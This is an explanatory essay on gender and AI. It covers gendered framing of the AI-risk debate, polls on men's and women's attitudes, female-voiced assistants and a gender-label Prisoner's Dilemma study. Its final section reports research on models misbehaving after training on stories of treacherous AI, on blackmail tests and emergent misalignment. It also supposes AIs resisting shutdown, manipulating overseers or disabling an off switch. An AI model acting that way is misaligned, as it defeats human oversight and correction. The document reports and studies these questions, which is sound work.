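Advocates of faster AI development often praise aggression and mock worry, but the best-known of them seldom explicitly call caution feminine. Women view AI more negatively than men do in most surveys, but men and women are about equally likely to worry that AI will end the human race. This counts against the view that the fear comes from male psychology, though the polls are too imprecise to settle the question.

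### Conquerors, masculine energy and hand-wringing

People code the same worry about AI as either masculine or feminine. Kielos-Marçal treats the fear of a conquering machine as a billionaire's fear, and so a masculine one. Many people who want AI companies to move faster portray the fear as timid and fussy, which are old insults for women and for men seen as unmanly. The same prediction can hardly be both too masculine and not masculine enough, so at least one of these labels has little to do with the prediction itself.

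The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. One of its most quoted lines, "We are not victims, we are conquerors", means in context that people master technology, not the other way round. The manifesto's imagery is martial. Andreessen calls humanity "the apex predator" and looks forward to "Technological Supermen". He also adapts a passage from the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's "Futurist Manifesto" (1909) that describes poetry as a violent assault on the unknown, replacing poetry with technology. Two points later, Marinetti glorifies war and "scorn for woman". Andreessen leaves that part out, and his list of patron saints includes Ada Lovelace as well as Marinetti. The manifesto's style and sources give readers good grounds to interpret it as masculine, but Andreessen doesn't praise masculinity or call caution feminine in it.

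Andreessen's argument about AI is not gendered. He says that slowing AI down will cost lives it could have saved, which he calls "a form of murder". Whether he is right depends partly on how many people AI might kill. He had addressed that risk four months earlier in "Why AI Will Save the World", where he wrote that AI is not a living being that evolution has primed to fight for survival, much as Pinker and LeCun argue. In the same essay, he promises every child an AI tutor that offers "the machine version of infinite love", which is closer to Hinton's image of AI as a mother than to the image of AI as a conqueror.

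In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "masculine energy" was good, that corporate culture had been trying to get away from it, and that a culture that "celebrates the aggression a bit more" had merit. He also said that feminine energy was good and that he wanted women to succeed in companies. Elsewhere in the conversation he predicted that AI would soon do the work of a mid-level engineer, but he did not connect the two subjects, so the remark about masculine energy does not show his views on AI safety.

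At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance complained that such conferences tend to be "too risk-averse" and said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He did not mention men or women. Nine days later, at a conservative conference near Washington, he complained that American culture tells young men to suppress "every masculine urge". Vance is evidently willing to talk about masculinity when that is his subject, which is a reason not to read it into the Paris speech, though a critic could see one outlook in both.

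The most explicit statement that caution is feminine comes from outside the AI debate. In "The Great Feminization" (2025), the journalist Helen Andrews argued that institutions with many women in them, such as universities and the law, come to favor feminine values over masculine ones, including "safety over risk". Mostly male professions also practice caution. Airline pilots, for example, work through a checklist before every takeoff. Even if Andrews is right about the institutions she describes, the sex of the people who favor caution doesn't show whether a particular danger deserves it.

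Opponents of AI rules also complain about nannies and scolds, words with a gendered history. Under English common law, only a woman could commit the offense of being a "common scold". Someone who uses the word today may not be referring to women, and much of the abuse in these disputes has no such history. When David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic in October 2025, he accused it of "fear-mongering" and of seeking rules that would favor it over its competitors. In lectures that autumn, the investor Peter Thiel said a modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". His examples were a woman, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, and a man, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

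Campaigners for regulation also use gender, sometimes more openly, as in the name of Mothers Against Media Addiction, an American group that campaigns on social media and chatbots. In September 2025 Megan Garcia told a Senate hearing about her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Much of her testimony's force came from her being his mother. But Matthew Raine, who had also lost a son, testified at the same hearing, and being a father did not make his evidence less valuable.

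Gendered language could still affect what people are willing to say. "Is Eco-Friendly Unmanly?" (2016), by Aaron Brough and colleagues, found that people judged a shopper with a reusable canvas bag to be more feminine than one with a plastic bag, whether the shopper was a man or a woman. Men were also more willing to choose green products after the researchers reassured them about their masculinity. If people also see caution about AI as feminine, some men will keep their worries to themselves, like the physicist who told Cohn that he "felt like a woman", and polls will understate how worried men are.

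### Women's more negative view of AI

According to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026), 43 percent of American women and 36 percent of men expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. The gap is larger for positive expectations, with 22 percent of men and 11 percent of women expecting a positive effect. The difference in outlook therefore reflects men's greater optimism at least as much as women's greater pessimism.

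British surveys also find that men are more positive about AI. King's College London (2026) found that students were much more positive about AI than the general public, but they still differed by gender, with 52 percent of male students and 39 percent of female students thinking it was good for humanity. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 adults to rate chatbots from 0 (will do more harm than good) to 100 (more good than harm). Men scored about 7 points higher than other respondents of similar age, education, politics and experience with chatbots. Only regular use made a bigger difference, at nearly 19 points. The respondents came from an online research platform, and 93 percent had tried a chatbot, so the sample probably leaves out many of the people who like AI least.

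Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 US adults how concerned they were about eight possibilities, such as faked election videos and robots that care for the elderly. After they adjusted for trust in science, experience with AI and other factors, women scored 0.27 points higher than men on a seven-point scale of concern. The difference was small, but gender was the only demographic factor associated with all four attitudes they measured. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* also reports that women are more anxious about AI and use it less.

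These questions are a poor measure of opinion about AI takeover. The closest item on Palm and colleagues' list is that robots might become conscious, but consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to seize power. A woman who expects AI to take her job would give Pew the same answer as one who expects it to kill everyone.

### A lottery and a company's plans

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues investigated why women are more skeptical, using a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians. Caltech reports that the survey dates from November 2023, and the results appeared in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. Participants rated whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits on a scale up to 10. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, so both averages fell slightly on the side of the benefits.

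Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* says women are "about 11% more likely" than men to think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. But women's average score of 4.87 is 11 percent higher than men's 4.38, so the figure seems to compare average scores, not numbers of people. The half-point difference is modest, and many men must have given higher ratings than the average woman.

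The first explanation they tested was that women are more averse to risk. To measure this, they asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50 percent chance of $2,000. On average the gamble pays

0.5 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $1,000

which is the same as the guaranteed sum. Someone who takes the sure money therefore isn't doing it for a higher average payout, and the researchers classed such people as risk-averse. Women chose it more often. The women who were less averse to risk were about as skeptical of AI as men were, according to Ulea, in *Women are more sceptical of AI than men*. One question about imaginary money is a crude test, though, since a person who is behind on the rent has a good reason to take the $1,000 whatever her temperament.

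The other explanation was exposure, meaning how much AI is likely to affect a person's livelihood, which the researchers estimated from education and occupation. AI can complement a job by making the worker more productive, or it can replace the worker, and women are more exposed to both effects. But Fortune (2026) reports that women saw AI as riskier than men did in both kinds of job, so fear of being replaced is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

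The study also included an experiment in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). The researchers varied the probability that this would benefit the company's workforce overall. When the gains were certain, men and women supported the plan about equally. As the gains became less certain, women's support fell faster than men's. This is better evidence than the lottery because the researchers changed the uncertainty themselves and saw the gap appear. Magistro concluded that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

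The experiment was about jobs, but it suggests how women could be more cautious about an AI takeover without thinking it any more likely. Suppose a man and a woman both put the chance of a takeover at 2 percent. He thinks the medical discoveries are worth that risk and she doesn't. They agree about how the machine might behave but not about which gambles to accept. The projection argument is about beliefs about the machine's behavior, but answers to survey questions about how worried people are, or whether they want AI companies to slow down, would reflect both those beliefs and people's willingness to accept risk.

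### Does worry keep women from using AI?

In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), Stephany and Duszynski analyzed 9,172 responses to a British government survey from 2023 and 2024. About 21 percent of men and 15.5 percent of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap between men and women was almost 17 percentage points among people who thought AI was a risk to mental health, and under 5 among people who were optimistic about AI's effect on society.

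The obvious reading is that worry discourages women from using AI more than it discourages men, but women who have little use for chatbots may also have less reason to think well of them. Stephany and Duszynski do not claim a cause, since the survey questioned different people each year. They also do not treat men's enthusiasm as the standard for women. The risks in their index (to mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs) are real enough for hesitation to be sensible. That helps correct talk of hand-wringing, though again none of those risks involves a machine that seeks power.

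Lack of familiarity with AI cannot explain all of the gap in attitudes. By February 2026, American men and women were equally likely to say they used chatbots, but women in the same survey were still more pessimistic (Pew Research Center, 2026). Even among the more than 1,000 AI experts Pew surveyed in 2024, 63 percent of the men but only 36 percent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States.

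### Polls on human extinction

Two American polls asked about extinction and reported men's and women's answers separately. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. Both polls also asked more general questions.

| Poll | Answer | Men | Women |
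|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | Feel positive about AI | 34% | 16% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Name robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction | 16% | 17% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Expect AI to affect society negatively | 40% | 50% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | 46% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 76% | 76% |

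The two polls agree closely. Women are much less positive about AI in general, but no more likely than men to connect it with extinction. The last row shows that three-quarters of American men want more regulation, which is surprising given that its supporters get called nannies and scolds.

Each poll had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of 3.8 points. The margin is roughly 5.4 points (3.8 × √2) for men or women alone and about 7.6 points for the difference between them. The 10-point gap in expectations about society is therefore probably real, but the polls could have missed a true gap of several points, in either direction, on extinction.

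The largest difference between men and women on the 2025 poll's list of causes was over asteroids, which 27 percent of men and 17 percent of women chose. Men projecting their ambitions onto the threat presumably does not explain that difference, which is another reason not to read too much into such figures.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* comes closer to measuring fear of AI takeover. It compares about 1,150 men and women on nine kinds of anxiety, including fear of a "cybernetic revolt". Women scored slightly higher on this fear, at 3.10 against 2.95, while men were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to AI. The difference on revolt is about an eighth of a standard deviation, so a person's sex hardly helps predict how much they fear one. It is also only just statistically significant. If men and women did not really differ, a gap this large would appear about four times in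 a hundred, and making nine comparisons raises the chance that at least one would show such a gap.

### Women in AI safety research

Good figures on the share of women among AI safety researchers are hard to find. Ulea reports that women are fewer than one in four AI professionals worldwide, but that figure includes people who don't work on safety. Surveys of effective altruists, from whom AI safety has recruited heavily, usually find that around two-thirds or more are men. It would be surprising if AI safety researchers were evenly split between men and women.

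Even if most AI safety researchers were men, that would not show that worry about AI appeals especially to men. Suppose 780 of 1,000 AI researchers are men and 220 are women, and a tenth of each group decides to work on safety. The new field would have 78 men and 22 women, although the women were just as likely as the men to join. Showing that men are more drawn to safety would require comparing the share of women in safety with the share in the fields it recruits from.

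Women have also done some of the field's most influential work on AI takeover. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra wrote a widely read essay arguing that the easiest route to very powerful AI probably leads to takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. Katja Grace has led the best-known surveys of what AI researchers expect, including how likely they think extinction is. Beth Barnes led the group that ran the test in which GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a captcha. These three examples don't show how many women do this work, but anyone who argues that fear of takeover depends on being male would have to account for them.

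### What equal worry implies about projection

If fear of takeover came from men projecting their own psychology onto machines, men should fear it more than women do. Neither the extinction polls nor the study of anxiety found this, which counts against the simplest version of the projection argument. It counts less against Pinker's version, because women could also make the mistake he describes. A woman who has lived with a domineering husband, for example, could easily imagine a machine behaving the same way.

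A defender could also point out that women are gloomier than men about AI in general, yet men worry just as much about extinction, and projection might explain why. But men may have heard more about the subject. In the 2025 poll, 68 percent of men and 44 percent of women said they understood the issues surrounding AI at least fairly well. "The end of the human race" also covers more than an AI takeover, and some respondents may have been thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a germ.

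Prominent speakers are a separate matter because they are not a sample of the public. Musk might be projecting even if nobody else is, and the number of worried men on a conference stage reflects whom organizers invite more than who worries.

If women worry more about AI, the reason may be that some men are unusually calm. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz studied how Americans rated the risks of hazards such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men gave lower ratings than everyone else, mostly because about 30 percent of them rated nearly everything as very safe. These men tended to be richer and better educated than average and to trust institutions and experts. If something similar is true of AI, a critic could try to discredit the skeptics of AI danger by arguing that their confidence comes from a comfortable position in society. This argument would have the same weakness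 as the one against the worried, since comfortable men may still be right that a hazard is safe.

Pollsters would learn more about this by asking people who fear an AI takeover what they think the AI would be trying to do, and comparing men's and women's answers, than by running a larger poll, which would not help much.

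## Why do assistants so often have women's voices, and does it matter?

Assistants often have women's voices because companies believe customers find those voices more helpful and pleasant. There is stronger evidence that people hold the stereotype behind this belief than that they generally prefer women's voices. The choice matters to how people judge danger because a gender label can change what they expect a machine to do. In one experiment, people expected partners labeled female to cooperate much more often than partners labeled male. But other experiments found that a machine's gender did not affect how much people trusted it or let it influence them.

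### How an assistant acquires a gender

When Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, American customers heard a woman's voice and could not change it to a man's until June 2013. Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014 and Google Assistant in 2016, all with women's voices. West, Kraut and Chew (2019) traced this history in a report for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. They found that Google took about a year to add a male voice and that Alexa and Cortana still had none in April 2019. Another team examined 70 voice assistants, including less famous ones, and found that more than two-thirds had only female voices.

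The voice is the most obvious gender cue, but companies add others. Siri's name comes from a Norse name that supposedly means "beautiful woman who leads you to victory". Microsoft named Cortana after a character in the video game *Halo* who appears as an unclothed woman. Google gave its assistant no human name, but its designers imagined a young woman from Colorado with a history degree and a love of kayaking, who had won $100,000 on a children's quiz show. This backstory gives the assistant's writers a consistent character.

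Assistants' scripts also differ by gender. According to West and colleagues, female versions use more personal pronouns and vaguer quantities, such as "a few" where a male version gives a number. People in focus groups found it unsettling to hear a man's voice read the female script. Samsung labeled the female voice of its assistant Bixby "chipper" and "cheerful" and the male voice "assertive" and "confident", but later removed the labels.

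Advertisements also present assistants in gendered ways. In a 2015 Apple commercial, the actor Jamie Foxx asks Siri whether it has a crush on him. In a 2018 advertisement, Google, intentionally or not, gave the male voice to the more independent system. The assistant that takes the user's orders has a woman's voice, while Duplex, which telephones a restaurant on its own and negotiates with a stranger, has a man's.

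Most assistants denied having a gender when asked. Siri compared itself to cacti and certain species of fish, and only Alexa answered that it was "female in character".

### The companies' reasons

Amazon told Business Insider that its research found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant, which makes people more likely to use a device for help and shopping. Amazon and Apple have also cited academic work on people's preferences. The best-known is *Wired for Speech* (2005), in which Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and Scott Brave argued that people automatically treat talking machines much as they treat one another. In an experiment that Nass and two colleagues published in 1997, 40 people learned about several subjects from computers with male or female voices. They rated the female-voiced computer the better teacher on love and relationships and the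 male-voiced one the better teacher on computers, although both presented the same material.

This does not show that people generally prefer women's voices. According to Nass and Brave, people hear women's voices as cooperative and helpful and men's as authoritative, so which they prefer should depend on the job. West and colleagues cite several examples. Japanese brokerage firms used a female voice to read out stock prices and a male one to confirm trades. In the late 1990s BMW reportedly recalled a navigation system in Germany because drivers objected to taking directions from a woman. Apple's choices are also hard to reconcile with a universal preference, since in 2019 Siri had a male voice by default in British English, French, Dutch and Arabic.

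Later research has supported the claim about stereotypes. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites studies from 2025 in which a voice alone triggered stereotyped judgments of a computer's competence. Evidence for the broader theory is less consistent. In another of Nass's experiments, people were politer about a computer's performance when the same computer asked for their opinion. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the test in 2023 and did not find this effect. She suggested that desktop computers have become too familiar to provoke a social response, which leaves open how people respond to newer machines that talk.

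There are other explanations for the female voices. West and colleagues point out that mostly male teams built the early assistants, and they doubt that more balanced teams would have made so many of them female. This may be right, but Apple's staff also chose the male British voice. The editor of a trade publication on voice technology has claimed that HAL made a generation of developers afraid of synthetic male voices, but IBM gave a man's voice to Watson, the computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

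### "I'd Blush If I Could"

The UNESCO report takes its title, *I'd Blush If I Could*, from Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch. By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that." When a user told an Amazon Echo that it was pretty, Alexa replied "That's really nice, thanks!", according to MIT Technology Review.

West and colleagues argue that such products teach people to expect women to be patient, obliging and available at all hours. They add that when an assistant with a woman's voice makes a stupid mistake, people hear a woman making it. The evidence for these claims was thin, and the report itself recommends studying whether gendered assistants change how men and women behave. A company could reasonably stop writing coy replies to insults before those studies are done.

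The obliging manner may also have affected ideas about safety. Writers invented Siri's modesty, but it was harmless in 2011 mainly because it could do little except look things up, send messages and set alarms. Customers spent years hearing a polite woman's voice from machines that could not do much damage, and they may have learned to associate the manner with harmlessness. Any such association is out of date, because companies can now give the same voice to an agent that writes software or moves money.

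The report also urged companies to stop making assistants female by default. Since 2021, Apple has asked new English-speaking users to choose a voice, and Amazon has offered a male voice for Alexa. But *Gender-Based Heterogeneity in Youth Privacy-Protective Behavior for Smart Voice Assistants* (2026) notes that companies still often ship voice assistants with female defaults.

### From Sky to Ani

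OpenAI offered a choice of voices from the start. *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how more than 400 actors auditioned in 2023 and five were chosen to voice Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The casting criteria included warmth and "an approachable voice that inspires trust". On September 11, 2023, two weeks before the voices went on sale, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson to provide a sixth. She declined, and he asked again on May 10, 2024. Three days later, OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, with the Sky voice.

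Altman had called *Her* his favorite science fiction film, and that week he posted the single word "her", as Fortune (2024) reported. Johansson hired lawyers, and OpenAI withdrew the voice on May 19. The company said Sky was another actress's natural voice. Records that reporters examined support this. In The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*, the actress's agent says OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client. So OpenAI apparently did not hire an impersonator, though Altman's post suggests he was happy for people to think of the film.

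The timing shows how much manner contributes to a persona. Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that's totally 'not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson'* reports that Sky had been available for almost eight months, but most users didn't seem to notice a resemblance to Johansson until GPT-4o came out. It calls the voice in the new demonstrations "flirtier". The voice was still based on the same actress, but it now laughed and teased.

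In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI went much further and added animated companions to its Grok app. The first human-looking one was Ani, a young blonde in a short black dress. Users could raise her affection for them by saying the right things, and eventually she would appear in lingerie. A male companion, Valentine, followed, with a personality Musk said he based on the brooding heroes of *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. That October Microsoft took the opposite approach and gave its Copilot assistant the form of Mico, a colorful blob with a face.

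Ani is an exception to the idea that feminine personas are always obedient. xAI's instructions for the character, which reporters later obtained, called for a codependent and extremely jealous girlfriend. An eager assistant encourages users to believe they are in charge, but a jealous companion may make them feel guilty for closing the app, so in this case the user is the one somebody might exploit. Valentine could do the same, since loneliness is not confined to men.

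### Exploitation and distrust in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, tested the effect of a gender label alone, without a voice or a face. They recruited 402 people in the United Kingdom to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, both players might get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

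The participants played a series of one-shot games, so nobody could build up trust with a partner or punish one for an earlier betrayal. Before choosing, they learned whether their partner was a human or an AI bot, and whether the partner was male, female, non-binary or without a gender.

The researchers also asked players what they expected the partner to do, which allowed them to distinguish two reasons for defecting. A player who expects cooperation but defects anyway is exploiting the partner. A player who expects the partner to defect, and so defects too, is showing distrust. (The second category is a little impure, because it includes selfish players who would have defected in any case.)

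People cooperated with humans in 50.7 percent of games and with bots in 47.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Their reasons for defecting differed more. Exploitation accounted for 29.9 percent of defections against humans and 41.1 percent of those against bots, and distrust for the rest. The partner's gender label made a larger difference:

| Partner's label | Cooperation with humans | Cooperation with AI | Defections from exploitation | Defections from distrust |
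|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 18.4% | 81.6% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 36.7% | 63.3% |

The last two columns combine human and AI partners. Bazazi and colleagues report that exploitation was most common against bots labeled female.

It would be easy to conclude that people are more willing to cheat a partner labeled female, but the figures suggest something else. Players cooperated with partners labeled female in 58.6 percent of games, and 90.2 percent of those cooperators expected cooperation in return. Adding the players who expected cooperation and exploited it gives the share who expected a partner labeled female to cooperate:

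(0.586 × 0.902) + (0.414 × 0.486) = 0.73

For partners labeled male, the same sum is:

(0.397 × 0.730) + (0.603 × 0.184) = 0.40

People expected a partner labeled female to cooperate 73 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a partner labeled male. Among players who expected cooperation, about 28 percent exploited it, regardless of the partner's label. Players exploited partners labeled female more often because they more often expected them to cooperate.

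The label therefore changed people's predictions, which matter most for judging danger. Expecting women to cooperate more has some basis, since women in the study did cooperate more than men. But with human partners the difference was only 5 points (52.9 percent against 47.9), while the difference in expectations was 33 points. The same expectation has no such basis for a bot, because labeling a program "female" gives no information about how it chooses.

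The evidence that people treat female-labeled bots worse than they treat women is weaker. People cooperated less with the bots, but this was the only one of four such comparisons to reach statistical significance, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The article is also inconsistent about distrust. In its summary, people distrust male-labeled bots more than male-labeled humans, but in its results section, distrust is most common toward male-labeled humans.

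Results might differ outside Britain. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, which did not vary gender, found that Americans cooperated with humans in 49 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma games and with AI in 36 percent. In Japan, people cooperated with humans and AI at almost the same rate.

### Chatbots that people take for men

People often assign a gender even to chatbots that only write. Across five studies with a total of 1,552 participants, Jared Wong and Jin Kim found that people were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than as female. The pattern could reverse when the researchers emphasized its ability to offer emotional support. People seem to have judged the chatbot by its job, much as Nass's participants judged their computer tutors.

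The pronoun a chatbot uses for itself can affect whether people perceive it as feminine or masculine. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), Japanese speakers saw ChatGPT use different words for "I". They perceived it as feminine when it used *atashi* and masculine when it used *boku* or *ore*. The formal *watashi*, written with a Chinese character, most often left its gender unclear.

In October 2026, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri had 1,060 American adults hold five three-minute text conversations with one of three recent language models (*A Cracked Mirror*, 2026). Before each conversation, the researchers told the model how masculine or feminine to seem, on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and participants then rated it on the same scale. When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint,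 3. This lean is small, and it applies to models told to be neutral, not to models given no instruction about gender.

Participants knew throughout that they were talking to software, but they still found gender in its typing style, terms of endearment and hobbies. One participant rated a chatbot instructed to be very feminine as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of "my husband or brother".

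A machine that seems masculine does not necessarily frighten people. Many people confide in ChatGPT, even if they take it for a man and would distrust a bot labeled male. A faint impression of maleness may affect them differently from an explicit label, and the stereotype that men are competent could offset the stereotype that they are selfish.

### Does a woman's voice make a machine seem safer?

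A human persona can increase trust in a machine that behaves no differently. In 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator with a self-driving car. People whose car had a name, Iris, and a woman's voice trusted it more than those whose car drove just as well without either, and they blamed it less for an accident that another driver caused. The experiment had no male version of Iris, so it does not show how much of the trust came from the car seeming female and how much from it seeming human.

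Femininity and humanness are hard to separate. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), listeners found an assistant with a feminine voice more humanlike than one with a masculine voice. According to *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), the same research also found that male users preferred an apologetic feminine assistant to a masculine one. A charming apology could be a problem if it makes people less likely to check whether the fault is gone.

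Several null results count against any simple rule about the effects of an assistant's gender. Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues played different assistant voices to 234 people in 2021. The listeners attributed stereotyped traits to the voices, but they trusted a gender-ambiguous voice about as much as the gendered ones. *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, presented at a conference in August 2026, describes two experiments on how much people accept a partner's influence when making decisions. Participants accepted less influence from women than from men, as earlier research would predict, but as much from female AI as from male AI.

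These findings are compatible with those of Bazazi and colleagues, because someone can think a bot is likely to cooperate without thinking its advice is good. The Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to the problem of AI takeover because the partner's interests partly conflict with the player's. If the result carries over, people will expect too much restraint from an agent with a feminine persona and too little from one with a masculine persona. But the stakes in the game were tiny, and a player who expects a bot to defect is not necessarily afraid of it.

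Fewer studies examine fear itself. A direct test would show everyone the same record of an AI agent disabling its off switch, but call the agent "Emma" for some people and "Jack" for others. Participants would then predict what the agent will do next and say whether they would let it keep running. If people were more forgiving of "Emma" than of "Jack" for the same behavior, that would be a safety problem.

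### Neutral voices, user choice and no persona

One remedy is a voice that is neither male nor female. In March 2019 a group of partners released Q, a sample voice pitched between 145 and 175 hertz, a range people often find ambiguous. Its makers tested it on more than 4,000 listeners. Other attempts have been less successful. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* used an "ambiguous" voice that listeners rated 3.93 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), well to the masculine side of the midpoint. The ratings also varied far more than those for the study's other two voices, so many listeners probably heard a gender but disagreed about which.

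They also found this voice more robotic than the others. A company trying to please customers would consider that a defect, but it may be an advantage for safety, because a machine-like voice gives people less reason to predict the assistant's behavior from what they know about women or men.

Letting users choose avoids imposing one stereotype on everybody, and it is cheap. It also means that users can pick the voice they already find most reassuring. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* raises a different difficulty. If two agents have the same personality and differ only in voice, then offering the choice risks "turning a design decision into a referendum on gender". But if designers make the female one warmer and more deferential, they have written the stereotype into the personality. (Whether such instructions also change the decisions a model makes is a separate question.)

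Some designers have tried to avoid a human persona. Kai, a banking chatbot that West and colleagues describe, has a deliberately ambiguous name, answers questions about its sex by explaining that it is a bot, and tells abusive customers to stop. The makers of another assistant, Kip, presented it as a penguin because people don't automatically assign a sex to penguins. Both products had narrow jobs and communicated in writing, which made neutrality easier. Fadaei and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot that can talk about anything will eventually mention something that sounds male or female to somebody.

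Customers can undo a gender-neutral design, as they did with the chatbot Replika. In 2019, West and colleagues praised Replika for avoiding gender by imitating its user's moods and way of speaking. Its makers later sold romantic relationships with customizable avatars, and many customers created girlfriends.

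## Can gendered stories and personas change what a model does?

Stories and personas can change what a model does, at least in tests, but there is little evidence on whether their gender matters. Small models behaved worse after training on documents about misbehaving AI, and Anthropic made Claude less likely to blackmail people by training it on stories about AIs that behave well. Models also reproduce stereotypes about men and women. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model with a male persona seeks power more often than the same model with a female one.

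### From text to character

If a separate program reads a model's finished answers aloud, changing the voice from a woman's to a man's cannot affect the answers. A persona written into the model's instructions can affect them, because the model processes the instructions before it produces anything. (Models that generate speech directly, as GPT-4o does, would need separate tests.)

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. To continue a courtroom drama it has to predict what a prosecutor would say, and to continue a story about a spaceship's computer it has to predict what the computer would do. Developers then train it further, rewarding some answers over others, until it dependably plays one character, the helpful assistant. Anthropic argues that developers don't have to teach these systems to act human, because they do so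 by default. Claude once promised to bring Anthropic's staff their snacks itself, dressed in a blue blazer and red tie. Software has no clothes, so the outfit presumably came from text about people, and it is a fairly standard one for a businessman. (Anthropic had nicknamed this copy of Claude "Claudius", which may have helped.)

A model could pick up treachery in the same way. If most of the AI characters in its training text betray people, it may treat betrayal as what an AI character does next. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Motives that screenwriters projected onto imaginary machines could then influence real ones. Zador and LeCun's point that machines never evolved would not rule this out, because a model can copy behavior without sharing the evolutionary history that produced it.

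If models copy fictional machines, a model with a man's name might resist shutdown openly, as HAL does, while one with a woman's name might manipulate the person who can shut it down, as Ava does. But the training text contains far more about ordinary men and women than about robots, so the model might just as well copy those people.

There is some evidence that models contain something like characters. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it misbehave much more widely. It concluded that this training strengthens a "misaligned persona", a pattern of activity inside the model rather than the name and manner users encounter. Further training on correct information could move the model back toward helpful behavior.

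### Stories of treacherous AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch, varying how much the training text discussed AI and whether the AIs in it behaved well. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AIs cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent, while adding documents about badly behaved ones increased misalignment. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). The tests were multiple-choice questions, so they did not measure how a model acts when it has access to, for example, somebody's email.

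In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to reproduce this effect in a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which AIs choose well, another on 230,000 in which they choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden differences between them.

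On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. That order did not hold in ordinary conversations, and the three models did not differ significantly on average when they worked as agents. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on stories of bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on stories of good AIs. In the conversation tests, both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made misbehavior more prominent to the model, however the stories ended. Blackmail was an exception, where the model trained on good AIs did better than the one trained on bad AIs.

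This result is the closest this research has to a failed replication, although the two teams used different models and different later training. It suggests that a model can learn how AIs are supposed to answer questions about dilemmas without becoming much more or less trustworthy when carrying out tasks.

The AI Futures Project has a stake in this question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may take over, and some critics complained that publishing such stories could help cause a takeover. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that the training after the text-prediction stage influences a model's values much more than the text-prediction stage does. Claude's training text includes many stories about AIs like the Terminator, but Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be. It even seems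 to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most writers on the internet do not.

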